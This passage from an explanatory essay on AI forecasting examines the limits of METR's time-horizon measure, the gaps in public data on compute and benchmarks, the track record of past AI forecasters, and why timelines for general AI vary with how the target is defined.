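Copying out a telephone directory and finding the flaw in a physical theory might each take a week, but nobody would expect a machine that can do the first to be close to doing the second. Critics of METR's measure argue that tasks can be hard in many unrelated ways, so a trend in one kind of long task may be weak evidence about another. Time is also a poor way to rank human achievements, since a discovery that took five years is not necessarily harder than one that took three.

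The length of even a single task depends on who does it. When METR tested some problems from its own software, outside contractors took much longer than the people who maintained the code. If a contractor needs ten hours for a repair and a maintainer needs one, an agent that succeeds at such repairs half the time has a ten-hour horizon by the contractor's time and a one-hour horizon by the maintainer's. METR found that agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. The measure may therefore be better suited to work that a newcomer could do than to work that relies on years of familiarity.

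The tasks are also unusually tidy. METR's researchers scored the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task involved a novel situation or a resource that could run out. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

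That last result is the best reply to the critics. A trend can be useful without measuring one underlying quantity, just as prediction loss can track many test scores without anyone knowing exactly why. But the comparison covered only the lower half of the messiness scale, so it supports extending the trend to somewhat messier software work much more strongly than to scientific discovery, where nobody knows beforehand what a solution will look like.

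### What the public data can support

The forecasts above link training computation, prediction loss, performance and dates. Researchers need several measurements of the same systems to test such links. Costa checked whether the public record provides these measurements for 62 AI systems, using evidence up to 12 August 2026.

He found training-compute estimates for 43 of the systems and METR horizons for 26, but only seven had both. Companies that release their models' parameters usually disclose enough to estimate training compute, but none of the 35 such systems in his sample had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The missing data are therefore concentrated among the most recent closed models, which matter most to a forecaster.

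Most of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record also came from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of them (73%). Costa calculated that a record this concentrated is equivalent to one with fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's choice of tasks makes progress look faster than it is, nearly all the horizon data will share the error, and adding another model to the chart won't correct it.

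When researchers replace a test with a harder one, whether progress seems to speed up can also depend on the scale used for scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentage points, a gain of 1 on MMLU went with a gain of about 1.3 on MMLU-Pro. On a scale that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, the ratio was close to 1. Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would require testing between 23 and 31 systems on both versions.

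This is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the sample himself, so the percentages describe that sample and not all AI systems. The shortage of systems with both measurements is still a serious problem for anyone trying to show that computing power predicts task length. It matters less for forecasts that plot horizons against release dates, since these don't need computation figures. Costa argues that forecasters should state which version of a test they used, how they joined it to earlier versions, and how far their sources depend on each other.

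### How forecasters have done

People have often predicted general AI too early, as Herbert Simon did in 1960. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like past forecasts that had failed. Forecasters tended to put general AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the forecast. More recently, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030.

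Forecasts of test scores, by contrast, have often been too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid experienced forecasters to predict results on several benchmarks. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that when Steinhardt repeated the exercise, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, still underestimated progress. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts, also said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

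These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different quantities. A forecaster can underestimate next year's mathematics score and also overestimate how close that score brings machines to general intelligence. Steinhardt's results are a good reason to expect higher scores than panels predict, but a weaker reason to expect general AI sooner, because nobody has been able to score forecasts of its arrival. Earlier failed forecasts don't show that today's are too early, since Simon had no comparable trends to extrapolate.

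### The same trends and different dates

Forecasters' dates depend heavily on what they are asked to predict. In a 2023 survey, thousands of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The 2023 survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the gap may come from the time companies would take to adopt the machines, but Sarma and colleagues also attribute differences like this to the wording of the questions.

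Metaculus, a forecasting website, needs questions that a definite event can settle. In July 2026 its community forecast August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for its "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a more demanding standard, a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

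| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system passes a fixed list of tests for "weakly general" AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system passes a harder list, including a robotics task | 2032 |
| Direct Approach, March 2026 | Training computation reaches the estimated requirement | about 2033 |
| Cotra, 2022 | AI transforms the economy | about 2040 |
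| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in non-physical work, given that this happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

Forecasters give the earliest dates for targets that are closest to a test score. Some of the spread in dates comes from who answered and when, but much of it comes from the difference between passing a list of tests and doing whatever people do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that surpasses people in 80% of fields could be very close to general AI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains.

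Epoch's own researchers have forecast later dates than their model now gives. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, in the version published by Epoch AI, argues for a 47% probability of transformative AI before 2043, which puts the even-odds date about a decade after the Direct Approach's current median.

The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest, differed from Epoch's model far more. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch's predictions for algorithmic progress and investment with theirs. This moved the date later, but the model still implied transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the same forecasters put the probability of transformative AI by 2070 below 20%.

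Their doubts must therefore have been mostly about the model's assumptions. Suppose transformative AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2070 if those assumptions are right, and a 10% chance if they are wrong. A forecaster who gives an overall probability of 20% must then have a credence of only one in eight that they are right:

(1/8 × 0.90) + (7/8 × 0.10) = 0.20

Someone who accepted the same computing trends but gave the assumptions a credence of three in four would arrive at 70%.
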